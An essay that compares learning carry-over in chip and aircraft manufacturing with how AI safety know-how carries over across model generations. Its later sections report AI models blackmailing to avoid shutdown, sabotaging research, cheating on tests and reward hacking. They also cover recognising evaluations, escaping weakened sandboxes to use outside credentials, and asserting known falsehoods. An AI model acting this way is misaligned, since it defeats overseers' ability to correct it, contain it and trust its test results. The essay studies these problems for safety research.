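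Copying also has drawbacks. To match the development plant, Intel had to equip its factories with machines that were no longer the newest. Terwiesch and Xu quote a marketing director at an equipment supplier who said that Intel used "some of the oldest equipment in the business". Appleyard and colleagues add that a company may have to scrap usable machines, or wait to adopt a better one until it can install it everywhere. They also worry that engineers who aren't allowed to experiment will lose interest or leave. Barrett admits that the rule drives many of Intel's people "nuts", because they think they should be free to tune their own plants.

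Most of Intel's competitors knew about the method but chose not to follow it. Terwiesch and Xu's model suggests that a company should follow it, freezing the recipe for a while even if changes are free, when it knows little about the process at the start, learning is difficult, small changes do a lot of damage, the product will sell for only a short time, and demand is rising steeply. In one of their simulations, a company with little initial knowledge makes no changes at first, invests heavily in learning, and starts to modify the recipe only when yields are satisfactory. The model covers a single plant, so it leaves out the benefits of sharing improvements among several. The Intel Foundation helped fund the research.

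Mowery saw Copy Exactly as a sign that engineers understood little about the process. According to the National Research Council report, he told the workshop that a company copies the whole system when it lacks the scientific knowledge to tell which parts matter. If he is right, better theory would let a company copy less without losing more in the transfer.

Copy Exactly transfers knowledge between factories, but not by itself between generations. Intel chose not to use it in development, where engineers need freedom to try new things. It may still help the next generation indirectly, because a company whose factories all run the same process knows how that process behaves when it works properly, and can more easily tell which problems a new one has introduced.

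### Why older experience stops counting

Cabral and Leiblein (2001), in *Adoption of a Process Innovation with Learning-by-Doing*, studied which chip makers around the world adopted a new process technology. Companies with production experience on the immediately preceding generation were more likely to adopt the new one. Cabral and Leiblein found no evidence that experience with older generations made a difference, or that a company learned from others in its region. Siebert likewise found no benefit from DRAM experience two generations back.

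A company can adopt a new process without having low costs. If it invested in the last generation, it probably has the money, customers and ambition to invest in the next, whether or not it learned anything useful. Consistent with this, large firms were more likely to adopt. The result on older generations is also uncertain, because most companies that ran the last process had also run the ones before it, which makes the separate effect of older experience hard to detect.

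Still, the plant studies suggest why older experience might add little. Suppose a company keeps 70% of its steps each time, as ME aimed to do, and the new steps replace old ones at random. Then 49% of the steps survive two changes and 34% survive three. If it keeps half, 25% survive two changes, and if it keeps 10%, as ST did, only 1% do. A company that has run the latest process already uses the surviving steps and has its own knowledge of them, so it can learn little from its older production that is both relevant and new. A company that skipped a generation would have to go back to its older experience.

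General skills such as tracing faults could last for many generations, but only if the company keeps the people who have them or teaches the skills to others. Hatch and Dyer (*Human capital and learning as a source of sustainable competitive advantage*, 2004) found that chip makers' investment in firm-specific skills significantly affected how well they learned. Appleyard and colleagues think much of the skill belongs to the organisation, so a rival that hired away a company's best process engineers would still struggle to reproduce what they had done there.

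How much experience carries over therefore depends partly on managers' decisions about how many steps to keep, whether to copy the machines, what to write down about failures, and whether the people who developed a process move with it. Two companies with the same cumulative output could start the next generation with very different amounts of useful experience. When ST replaced all but one member of its development team, it may have lost much of what the team had learned, but its production figures would not have reflected the loss.

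## A factory that made five product generations at once

Egelman, Epple and colleagues (2013) had much fuller records of a single factory than the industry-wide studies had. They obtained ten years of weekly data on output and employment, surveyed engineers and trainers, and spent 19 days on site. *Management Science* published their 2013 paper, *Learning by Doing in a Multi-Product Manufacturing Environment*, in 2017 as *Learning by Doing in Multiproduct Manufacturing*.

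The factory belongs to an American firm that moved its production to a developing country between 2001 and 2004. Its work is labour-intensive assembly and testing of high-technology hardware components, so it is a comparison case for chip fabrication, not an example of it. A new generation of the firm's main product has better components but a similar size, shape and use. By contrast, about half the steps in a typical new chip process are new, so experience should carry over more easily in this factory than in a chip plant.

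The firm's customers expected a better version of the main product every 6 to 18 months, and the factory kept making the old generations alongside the new ones. The five generations made up 86% of its output. The rest was 14 other kinds of product, some a tenth the size of the main one and others nine times as large. Customers also ordered their own versions of both the main product and the others, with extra tests, special performance limits or different labels. The factory made almost 7,000 versions in all.

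### What the mix of generations was worth

Egelman and colleagues measured how far the generations overlapped with an index:

overlap = 1 − (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + s₄² + s₅²)

Each s is one generation's share of the main product's shipments that week. The index is 0 when the factory makes a single generation, 0.5 for two in equal numbers, and 0.75 for four in equal numbers. The index rose from 0 to 0.5 between 2005 and 2006, and later reached 0.75.

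They then related each week's output to the number of workers, cumulative output, the overlap index, the share of unrelated products, and the number of customer versions per unit shipped. With the same workforce, each doubling of cumulative output raised weekly output by 22%, so each unit took about 18% less labour. The coefficient on overlap was 0.48, with a standard error of 0.12. The rise in the index from 0 to 0.5 was therefore associated with 27% more output from the same workforce, and the full rise to 0.75 with 43% more.

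These gains may be overestimated, because the equation estimates a surprisingly small effect from adding workers, with a 1% increase in workers raising output by only 0.26%. At that rate, the fivefold growth in the workforce over the period explains a 1.5-fold increase in weekly output, which actually grew more than sixteenfold. If extra workers contributed more than the equation estimates, then learning, overlap and other factors explain less of the growth.

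The overlap index also rose for most of the period, so any other lasting improvement in the factory could look like a benefit of overlap. Egelman and colleagues checked for this and found no significant effect from a time trend or from the introduction of faster testing equipment. Managers might also have chosen the mix of products to suit how well production was going, so the researchers predicted the mix from customers' earlier orders. The coefficient was then 0.43, but the standard error doubled to 0.24. The effect probably exists, though one factory's history is too short to estimate its size precisely.

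### How much the old output counted

To find out whether carry-over explains the benefit of overlap, Egelman and colleagues gave each generation its own stock of experience:

E = own output + r × output of older generations + d × output of newer generations + u × output of unrelated products

Here r is the carry-over weight, d is the weight on learning that passes from newer generations to older ones, and u is the weight on unrelated products. Unrelated products had their own stock, in which the main product's output had a separate weight. The factory did not record productivity by generation, so the equation uses an average of the stocks, weighted by each product's share of that week's shipments.

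The table gives three versions of the estimates, with standard errors in brackets.

| Weight | One r throughout | Separate r for the first year | Separate r, other routes set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older to newer generations | 1.40 (0.55) | – | – |
| Older to newer, first year | – | 3.04 (1.81) | 2.95 (1.22) |
| Older to newer, later | – | −0.65 (1.20) | 0.50 (0.84) |
| Newer to older generations | −2.67 (0.79) | −1.90 (1.21) | 0 |
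| Unrelated products to main product | 0.59 (1.72) | 6.73 (5.27) | 0 |
| Main product to unrelated products | −0.13 (0.30) | −0.13 (0.53) | 0 |

In the first version, each unit of a newer generation erases almost three units of experience with the older ones. That is hard to believe, and Egelman and colleagues suspected that they had the timing of carry-over wrong. They let r differ between a generation's first year and later years. Nearly all the carry-over then fell in the first year, and the backward effect was no longer significant.

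A first-year weight of about 3 would mean that the factory learned as much about the new product from making one old unit as from making three new ones. The plausible range runs from about 0.6 to 5.3, so the data are also compatible with a weight of 1, which would make old and new units equally useful for learning. Even the bottom of that range is well above the weight of 0.18 that Goldberg and colleagues estimated for foundries. But the estimate is this precise only in the last column, which assumes that no learning carries over from newer generations to older ones or between unrelated products. Without that assumption, the estimate is 1.7 standard errors from zero.

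Suppose the factory has made a million units of one generation and 100,000 of the next. With r = 1, its experience with the new generation is eleven times what it would be without carry-over, and at the estimated rate of learning the same workforce could make about twice as many new units. With r = 0.6 it could make about 1.7 times as many, and with r = 3 about 2.7 times as many. The advantage is large across this range because the factory has made so many old units.

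Carry-over explains only part of the benefit of overlap. In the last version, the coefficient on the index is 0.37, down from 0.48, so the full rise in overlap is still associated with about 32% more output. Egelman and colleagues attribute the rest to other synergies between generations made side by side.

Managers gave two examples of how the factory reused what it had learned. Engineers reorganised the testing equipment so that it worked faster and could handle several generations. When new EU rules on hazardous substances forced the factory to alter many products, it tried making changes in blocks instead of one at a time, and then adopted the practice. The chip maker ME did the opposite, spreading changes out so that faults were easier to trace. Making changes in blocks may suit a factory where interruptions are a bigger problem than hard-to-find faults.

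### Unrelated products and customers' versions

Egelman and colleagues found no significant carry-over between the main product and the unrelated ones. The weight on the main product's output as experience for unrelated products is −0.13 with a standard error of 0.30, which rules out anything close to full carry-over. The estimate for carry-over from the unrelated products to the main one has a standard error of 1.72, which is too large to rule out a substantial effect.

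Making different versions for customers lowered productivity. The association is strong, at more than nine standard errors, but some of it may come from how Egelman and colleagues measured variety. They divided the number of versions by units shipped, so anything that reduced a week's shipments also raised its measured variety. Using earlier orders to predict variety gave a similar result, but this does not fully solve the problem, because low orders also lead to low shipments. The size of the effect is also unclear, since different calculations in the paper imply quite different answers. An engineer at the factory did confirm that a mix of different casings on the line was hard to handle.

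### Forgetting at Lockheed

Egelman and colleagues found no sign of organisational forgetting, the loss of a company's production experience over time. Their estimate rules out a loss of more than about 14% a year. Benkard (2000), in *Learning and Forgetting*, had found a much faster loss at Lockheed, which built 250 L-1011 TriStar airliners between 1970 and 1984. Lockheed gave him the labour hours for each plane, so he did not have to infer costs from prices.

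The 112th plane took 226,000 hours, about a sixth as many as the first. After that the hours rose again, although the ordinary learning curve allows them only to fall. Benkard explained the rise by letting experience decay:

experience this month = δ × experience last month + planes built last month

The estimated share of experience that survived each month, δ, was 0.96, so only 61% was left after a year. Production had swung between 4 and 42 planes a year, and Lockheed laid off workers when production was low. Its union contract also let senior workers move into vacant jobs and displace junior ones during layoffs, so filling one opening could make as many as ten people change jobs.

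In 1978 Lockheed introduced the L-1011-500, a version with a shorter fuselage and fewer doors, and built it on the same line as the older versions. Benkard estimated that each plane of one type counted as 0.70 of a plane of experience in building the other, with a standard error of 0.07. The first -500 therefore needed about 25% more labour than an older version would have at that point. If Lockheed had built the two types in equal numbers from then on, both would have continued to need about 11% more labour than a single type made at the same total rate.

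Forgetting and incomplete carry-over are hard to separate here because hours were already rising when the -500 arrived. When Benkard assumed full carry-over, the estimated loss of experience rose from 39% to about 45% a year. *Dynamic Efficiencies of the 1997 Boeing-McDonnell Douglas Merger* (An and Zhao, 2019) reanalysed the Lockheed data with other manufacturers' production added. It found a similar rate of forgetting, 43% a year, but almost complete carry-over between versions of the same aircraft, with a weight of 0.97. Lockheed's loss of experience is therefore better established than the setback from switching to the -500.

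Benkard suggests that forgetting matters most where the work is labour-intensive, individual workers do much of the learning, and staff turnover is high. The components factory was labour-intensive too, but demand for its products kept growing, and some of what it had learned was built into its testing equipment and procedures. Steady production may have done as much to prevent forgetting as embedding that knowledge in equipment and procedures did.

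### New variants in a car plant

*Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing* (Levitt, List and Syverson, 2012) tracks defects instead of costs at a car plant that made nearly 200,000 cars in a year, just after the company had redesigned both the car and the production process. The average fell from about 70 defects per car to about 20 in eight weeks, and to about 10 by the end of the year.

The plant introduced three variants on the same platform, with similar frames and engines. Model 2 started 17 weeks after Model 1, and Model 3 another 13 weeks later. Model 2 began with fewer defects than Model 1 had at its launch but many more than Model 1 had by then, and it caught up in four weeks. Model 3 also began badly and never caught up. In the last 12 weeks of the year, it had about 16 defects per car, compared with about 8 for the other two.

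Starting a new variant could also disrupt production of an older one. Defects on Model 1 rose by about 9% while the plant was increasing output of Model 2, and by about 30% during the start of Model 3. Defects on Model 2 did not rise when Model 3 arrived. Model 3 was a specialised version of Model 1, and Levitt and colleagues suggest that fixing its problems took resources away from Model 1.

Workers on a second shift watched the first shift for a week, and from their first days on the line their cars had fewer defects than the first shift's. Levitt and colleagues conclude that much of the plant's knowledge was in its equipment and organisation. For example, workers wrote problems on a team whiteboard, and managers came by about every two weeks to fix what they could. In the published article, Levitt, List and Syverson (2013) say that workers were an important channel for learning but did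 not retain most of the knowledge themselves.

The evidence of forgetting is weaker here than at Lockheed. The estimates imply that the plant lost 3% to 7% of its experience a week, but allowing for forgetting barely improved the model's fit, and the estimate from weekly data is statistically compatible with no loss.

### Overlap and similarity

A company whose production experience fades needs to start the new product soon after building the old one. By Benkard's estimates, a plane of the older type built last month adds as much experience for building the -500 as 0.70 of a -500. If Lockheed had stopped building the older type and waited a year before starting the -500, the same plane would have counted as about 0.43, and after two years as about 0.26. A gap in production matters less in a plant that loses little of its experience, as long as the equipment and procedures that hold the knowledge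 stay in use.

Overlap does not guarantee carry-over. Adjacent DRAM generations also overlapped a good deal, but Irwin and Klenow estimated weights near zero for several of them. Overlap can also hurt the older product. Model 1's extra defects in the car plant fit what Hatch and Mowery saw in chip plants, where engineers left older processes to debug new ones. A manager at the components factory likewise said that the factory concentrated its process improvements on the newer generations. Overlap may therefore help the new product partly by hurting the old one, so an economist who measures only the new one would overstate the benefit to the company.

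Similarity also seems to matter. An and Zhao estimate the weight at 0.97 between versions of one aircraft model, but 0.24 between different models. Lockheed made no other wide-body airliner, so they used the DC-10, which its rival McDonnell Douglas built nearby, as a stand-in for a second Lockheed model. The 0.24 is therefore an estimate of learning from a neighbouring company, and carry-over within one company could be higher.

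How similar two products look is a poor guide to how much experience will carry over. Defects jumped with the car variants, which shared a platform but each needed their own parts and assembly procedures. They did not jump when a second shift of different people built the same car. Benkard interprets his weight of 0.70 as the share of production tasks that the two types of plane had in common. On that reading, the chip maker ME, which tried to keep at least 70% of its steps from one process to the next, could expect a weight near 0.7, and ST, which kept about 10%, could expect one near 0.1. These are rough guesses, because general skills such as tracing faults may also carry over.

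## What carry-over would mean for AI safety work

The chip studies measured how much experience with one generation lowers the cost of the next. The same question applies to safety know-how, meaning the methods, tools, data and staff skill that developers use to make AI models behave safely and to check that they do. The more of this know-how carries over, the less of the problem developers have to solve again with each release, and releases now come every few months.

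### What a model generation is

Developers build a large AI model in two stages. In pretraining, they train it to predict text and other data from a huge collection, which gives it general knowledge and abilities. They then train it further to make it useful. Much of this training is reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times and the training reinforces whatever scored well. The second stage also includes alignment training, meant to make the model act on the values and rules its developer intends.

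A new model can come from a new pretraining run or from further training of an existing model. Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, is not a modification of an earlier model, according to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*. Google built every later member of the family on Gemini 3 Pro, according to its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026). The cards that Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, published for *Gemini 3.6 Flash*, *Gemini 3.7 Flash* and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (all 2026) describe each model as built on the one before. Google DeepMind's dated list, *Model cards*, has 3.5 Flash in May 2026 and 3.8 Flash at the start of September. Google had meanwhile started pretraining Gemini 4, as it announced in *Introducing Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.5 Flash-Lite, and 3.5 Flash Cyber*, and the list included a card for Gemini 4 Argon by mid-October.

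A new pretraining run resembles a new manufacturing process, and further training resembles redesigning a chip on a process the factory already runs. DRAM makers had fewer problems with redesigns than with new processes, so more safety know-how should carry over from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash than from Gemini 3 to Gemini 4. Version numbers don't reliably show which kind of change has happened. Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the retirement schedule for the company's Claude models, lists Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5 but doesn't show which of them share a base model.

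The earliest possible retirement dates on Anthropic's list seem to fall one year after release. If so, Anthropic released those five Opus models between 5 February and 22 September 2026. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 in November 2026, 14 months after release. OpenAI releases models at a similar pace. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model*) and announced a successor two months later in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A DRAM generation lasted three to five years. Frequent releases probably mean smaller changes, which leave more of the old know-how usable, but they also give developers less time to learn from each model.

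### The argument over learning from today's models

Jan Leike, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, argues for learning from current models in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He was nervous in early 2025 because several models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning cheated on programming tests, lied, or blackmailed people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down. By the end of the year, newer models did much better in automated audits, in which one AI model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Leike's main lesson was that simple fixes work. His colleagues made training data aimed at one kind of failure, which then almost disappeared from later models. He expects capabilities to rise in small steps, so developers can adjust their safeguards with each model.

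Leike does not expect today's alignment methods to work indefinitely. He writes that alignment is still "on easy mode" because people can read and understand what the models produce. He plans to build a model that is as good as human researchers at alignment research, and trustworthy enough to do it, and then have that model work out how to align superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He therefore needs today's methods to carry over for only a limited number of generations.

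Boaz Barak, a computer scientist, also sees models becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but he writes in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) that the improvement has not kept up with the higher stakes.

The opposing argument is about failures that developers cannot see. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), the alignment researcher John Wentworth accepts that trial and error can fix the problems people notice, but concludes that an AI catastrophe would most likely come from a problem it cannot fix. In one of his examples, an executive pays programmers to reduce the error messages on a dashboard, so they stop reporting errors and the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks the same happens in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it towards higher ratings. The training removes the faults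 that raters notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook.

Developers may also not know what to look for. Wentworth imagines a user who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator and gets one that works as promised, but never thinks to ask whether someone could easily turn it into a bomb. His historical example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but harmed people over decades in ways that no laboratory test of the fuel would have revealed.

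In *The Plan* (2025), Wentworth adds that trial and error usually works badly in engineering unless theory has already narrowed the search. Chip history only partly supports him. Copy Exactly let Intel match yields across factories without knowing which details mattered, but Intel could measure the finished chips, and the physics of transistors was already well understood.

Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, takes a position between these two. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) he describes current models as pretty well aligned, but thinks developers have met only the easy versions of the hard problems. The models that misbehaved wrote out their bad reasoning in plain text, and researchers could easily invent scenarios that exposed the misbehavior.

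Hubinger gives a reason to expect this to change. Pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, including fictional AIs and a superintelligence, whose behaviour the model has to guess. A weak model imitates a superintelligence badly, so RL selects simpler characters that do better on the tasks. A more capable model can imitate one well, and RL may then select a character that has bad aims and can hide them. Developers' experience with today's crude misbehaviour might not help them detect such a character.

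He worries most about RL on long tasks in the real world, such as running a business, because these tasks reward gaining money and influence. In early 2024 he estimated a 20% to 25% chance that this training would be catastrophic, and he thinks developers have barely begun it. But his estimates also show how current models can be informative about later ones. He lowered his estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from pretraining alone from 5–10% to 1–5%, after developers scaled up pretraining substantially without producing a model with harmful goals of its own.

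Much of the disagreement is about whether dangerous failures will first appear in mild, visible forms. The misbehaviour of 2025 is weak evidence that they will, since people could only count the failures they could see. But even if developers must get the first really dangerous model right on the first attempt, they could still learn a great deal from earlier models about how to do it. Max Harms considers a version of this in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), asking whether a developer could start with an AI that accepts correction in situations like those in its training and carefully work towards one that accepts it everywhere. He thinks an attempt to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would probably fail.

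### Chip terms applied to safety

Leike, Hubinger and Wentworth do not compare safety work with chip manufacturing or estimate a carry-over weight for it. The mapping below is an inference from the chip studies.

| Term | Chip making | Safety work |
|---|---|---|
| Experience | Cumulative output | Work on models so far, such as audits run and failures fixed |
| Unit cost | Cost of one working chip | Staff time and computing needed to bring a model up to a set safety standard |
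| Yield | Share of chips that work | Share of test scenarios in which the model behaves acceptably |
| Old and new generation | 64K and 256K DRAM | A model and its successor |
| Carry-over weight (r) | New chips that teach as much as one old chip | Hours of work on the new model that teach as much as one hour on the old |
| Spillover | Learning from other chip makers | Learning from other developers, for example through published methods |

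Suppose a team spent 1,000 hours making one model meet a safety standard and needs only 300 hours to do the same for its successor. If a team with no experience would have needed 900 hours, the earlier 1,000 hours saved 600, so r is 0.6.

In practice, nobody can observe the 900 hours the work would take without experience, because every developer already has some. Irwin and Klenow could compare many makers of each memory chip, but only a few companies develop the most capable AI models, and they learn from one another's published work and use different tests. A successor model might also need fewer hours because it was easier to make safe from the start, not because its developer had more experience.

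### Where the know-how sits

Some safety know-how lies in people's skills and written methods. Leike's team audits a model, finds a failure, makes training data to correct it, and audits again. This routine doesn't depend on a particular base model, so staff can use it on a completely new one, much as engineers at the chip maker ME carried a new process from one factory to another. The company has to keep those people, or get them to record what failed as well as what worked. Unlike chip engineers' methods, though, the routine depends on people understanding what the model has done, which both Leike and Hubinger expect to become harder.

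Tools and data are the easiest to carry over, because a developer can copy its test scenarios, auditing software and training data to the next project in minutes. But a copied tool may not work on the new model. A classifier trained to block dangerous requests may miss requests phrased in new ways, and researchers may have to rebuild a tool that reads a model's internal signals when those signals change.

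Data can also carry a fault from one model to the next. Leike reports that his colleagues found a dataset that had made Claude Opus 4.5 much more prone to evaluation awareness, the recognition that it may be in a test. After they removed the dataset, the model showed less evaluation awareness and misbehaved less. If they had missed the dataset, they might have used it to train later models.

AI models are now among the tools. By Leike's account, Claude was writing almost all of the team's research code by January 2026 and doing most of the reading of test transcripts. This moves know-how from people into something the company can copy. It also means a blind spot in the model reading the transcripts could affect the checks on its successor.

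The remaining place is the trained model. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. If the developer trains the same model further, the successor starts with the old model's behaviour, both good and bad. If the developer pretrains a new model, it starts with new weights, and the old model can help only indirectly, for example by writing or grading training data.

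Even when developers train the same model further, not everything carries over. In Google DeepMind's automated tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash was about as safe as 3.7 Flash overall, but its multilingual safety score was 5.4 percentage points worse. Google's staff checked the flagged answers and judged nearly all to be false alarms or not serious, so the real decline may be small.

Google also reused its earlier assessment of dangerous capabilities. It had tested 3.7 Flash and found that the model reached none of the levels that would call for extra precautions. Since 3.8 Flash had no meaningful new capabilities in the relevant areas, Google concluded that it was unlikely to reach those levels either. This saves much work and is reasonable when the two models are very similar, but it would be a poor argument about a newly pretrained model.

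### Where the comparison breaks

A faulty chip usually fails a test. A fault in a model's behaviour may appear only in a situation that nobody tried, so a test score mixes two things:

measured failure rate = true failure rate × share of failures that the tests catch

If a model misbehaves in 10% of situations and the tests catch half of these failures, the measured rate is 5%. If its successor misbehaves just as often but the tests catch only a tenth of the failures, the measured rate is 1%. The developer would see a fivefold improvement even though the actual rate had not changed. A chip maker can make a similar mistake, but its customers soon find out which chips don't work.

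A chip also behaves the same way on a test bench as in a computer, whereas a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so tests would catch a smaller share of its failures. Leike's best guess, based on methods that examine the model's internal workings, is that recognising tests accounts for little of the progress in Anthropic's models up to Opus 4.5. He does not extend this to other companies' models. Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognising tests, so an estimate for one generation may not hold for the next.

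A good yield also means something different for AI. A chip maker with a 90% yield throws away the faulty 10%, so its customers get working chips. An AI developer runs many copies of one model, all with the same faults, so it cannot discard the bad ones beforehand and keep the rest. If the model misbehaves in one conversation in 10,000, it will do so about 100 times in a million conversations. Its average score can therefore improve while its worst failures stay as likely as before.

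Safety work also has no agreed unit of output, whereas economists studying chip manufacturing could count chips. An hour spent rerunning a familiar test and an hour spent discovering a new kind of failure are much less alike than two chips. Any carry-over weight for safety would therefore depend on the choice of unit, and a developer could make its experience look large by counting routine tests.

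Finally, more capable models can change the problem. Finer patterns changed it somewhat for chip makers, but they could still test whether a new chip worked. If a model's work becomes too complicated for people to judge, developers lose the ability to test whether their methods worked, as well as some of the methods themselves. A carry-over weight estimated on models that people can follow would be a poor guide to models that they cannot. Carry-over could even be negative if developers came to trust clean results too much because their methods had worked on visible failures.

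### What would count as evidence

Showing carry-over requires at least the same measure taken on successive models and the name of the method the developer reused. Most public comparisons have only one of the two. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a new test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, went beyond the authorised target in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra did so in none. This is a large change on a single test. But OpenAI also describes GPT-6 Astra as the product of advances in pretraining, RL and alignment, so the two results don't show how much of the change came from reused methods, new methods or the model's greater ability.

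The measure also has to stay the same. Google DeepMind ran the same tests on 3.8 Flash and 3.7 Flash, but warns that it has improved the tests and that the results are not directly comparable with those in earlier model cards. Adding up the changes reported in successive cards would therefore give a misleading trend. Running each new test on the old models too would keep results comparable while allowing the tests to improve.

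These tests are possible only while the old models are available. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model, and acknowledges that researchers lose access to models they need for comparisons. It has committed to preserving the weights, so its own staff could still run the tests, but for now outside researchers have to test a generation during the year or so that it stays on sale.

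A stronger test would separate the effect of the reused method from the effects of everything else that changed. A developer could train the successor twice, with and without the old method, and compare the results in situations that the method's designers had not used. The difference would show what the method contributed. The developer could also record the extra staff time spent adapting it. A second training run would be expensive for a leading model, so researchers are more likely to do this with small models or a short period of further training.

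Even that comparison would miss failures that the tests cannot catch. Hubinger recommends studying "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a known flaw to check whether their methods find it. Researchers could plant the same flaw in an old model and its successor and run the same audit on both. If the audit found the flaw in the old model but missed it in the new one, the audit would not have carried over, however good the new model's ordinary test scores were. Finding it in both would be less conclusive, because a planted flaw may be easier to find than one that arises in normal training.

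## Alignment training on successive models

Researchers use the term generalisation for whether a model's good behaviour extends to situations that its training did not include, and they can test this on a single model. Testing for carry-over, which is whether the same training method works again on the next model, takes at least two models.

A training method can generalise poorly across tasks but carry over well to later models, or the reverse. Suppose a developer trains a model on thousands of programming tests to stop it cheating on them, and the model still cheats at bookkeeping. The training has generalised poorly, but it carries over well if the developer can repeat it on every successor and get the same narrow fix. Conversely, training that made one model honest in every setting might do little for a successor with a different base model.

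People use each new model for things they did not do with the last one, so training that generalises poorly can look adequate until a successor is put to new uses. This happened to Anthropic with its Claude 4 models in 2025.

### Teaching Claude the reasons

The problem surfaced in tests built on fictional dilemmas. In one, the model reads a company's emails and learns that the man about to wipe it is having an affair. Claude 4 models sometimes threatened to expose him, and models from other companies did similar things. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour to a gap in Anthropic's safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats in which Claude used no tools. That training had been enough for earlier models, which people mainly talked to, but not for a model that reads email and acts by itself.

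Kutasov and colleagues think that when safety training does not cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining about how AIs behave, much of it probably from science fiction. Consistent with this, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The researchers tested remedies by further training Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, or their base models. Anthropic pretrained both before publishing the dilemmas, so their pretraining data could not have included them. The table gives Sonnet 4's average rate of misbehaviour on three dilemmas (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime) after different kinds of extra training. A token is a word or part of a word.

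| Extra training data | Size | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI does not take the bad option | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also reasons about its ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more data | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

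Examples of good conduct alone helped little, even though they closely resembled the test. Examples that included the reasons for the conduct worked much better. The advice chats did as well as the largest set of dilemmas with 1/28 as much data, even though in the chats the user faced the dilemma and the AI had no tools to act with. Their quality depended mainly on the last preparation step, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step the rate was 19%.

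The separate audits matter more than the test, because a model can do well on a test just by practising on something similar. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test did not reduce misbehaviour in Anthropic's broader automated audits. The model trained on advice chats did better on an older version of those audits and had the best overall score of the experimental models. Kutasov and colleagues call training on the test risky because it hides the symptom that would have revealed a wider problem.

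They also trained base models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs that behave admirably. In the best version, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, though neither the documents nor the stories were about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning in a Haiku-sized model, which is encouraging because a successor often begins as the old model with more such training. But that reinforcement learning was aimed at making the model harmless. Training a more capable successor also involves a great deal of reinforcement learning that rewards finishing tasks, and the experiment does not show that the benefit would last through that.

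### Later Claude models

As of the paper in May 2026, Anthropic had applied these techniques to every production model from Claude Opus 4.5 onward. Opus 4.5 scored 0% on the dilemmas. Kutasov and colleagues report improvements but say they have no systematic evidence of how the methods scale to more capable models.

The best comparison here is between models that Anthropic trained differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 are the only production models that it trained on dilemmas resembling the test. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate fell almost to zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or either of the Claude 4.6 models. Even the near-zero figure may understate the problem, since *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that Sonnet 4.5's overall misbehaviour rate rose from 0% to about 8% when researchers partly suppressed its evaluation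 awareness. The comparison fits the idea that teaching a model reasons carries over to new situations, while training it on the test fixes only similar ones. But Anthropic also improved its training data, training environments and rewards over the same period, and no published experiment trains Opus 4.5 without the new techniques.

Anthropic has applied one test to several later models, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). It deliberately weakened a sandbox, a closed computing environment that limits what a program can reach, and counted how often each model used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, did so in 39% of scenarios. The rate was 3.3% for Opus 5.5, released in September, and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, released in November. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls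 Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports a lower tendency to escape in controlled tests.

The 39% is evidence against the earlier methods carrying over. Mythos 5 came out a month after Kutasov and colleagues wrote that Anthropic used those methods on every production model, so it very probably received them. If so, training that had nearly eliminated blackmail did not stop the model from trying to access credentials it should have left alone. Kutasov and colleagues had warned of a similar problem, saying they did not expect their methods to prevent reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, if the training environments encouraged it.

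Anthropic had also seen this kind of recklessness before. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, early versions of that model sometimes took excessive measures to finish a difficult task. All the severe incidents happened before some of the company's most effective training. Perhaps that training only partly carried over to Mythos 5, or perhaps the test with the weakened sandbox measures a milder and more common kind of overstepping.

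The drop from 39% to about 3% is too large to be chance. The remaining difference between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is about what chance would typically produce between two equally safe models, even with 10,000 scenarios for each. The scores alone cannot distinguish between several explanations for this pattern. Anthropic may have found a remedy after Mythos 5, used it on Opus 5.5, and then used it successfully again on Mythos 5.2. Alternatively, each model may have needed its own remedy, the two newer models may have shared weights that already had the good behaviour, or Mythos 5.2 may have held back because it more often suspected a test.

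Other behaviour did not improve at the same pace. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1, which came between Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5, was less honest under pressure than its recent models. It more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. An outside tester also saw it exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside the sandbox, which Anthropic rated as a low-severity incident. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates that model's alignment risk as very low, but higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

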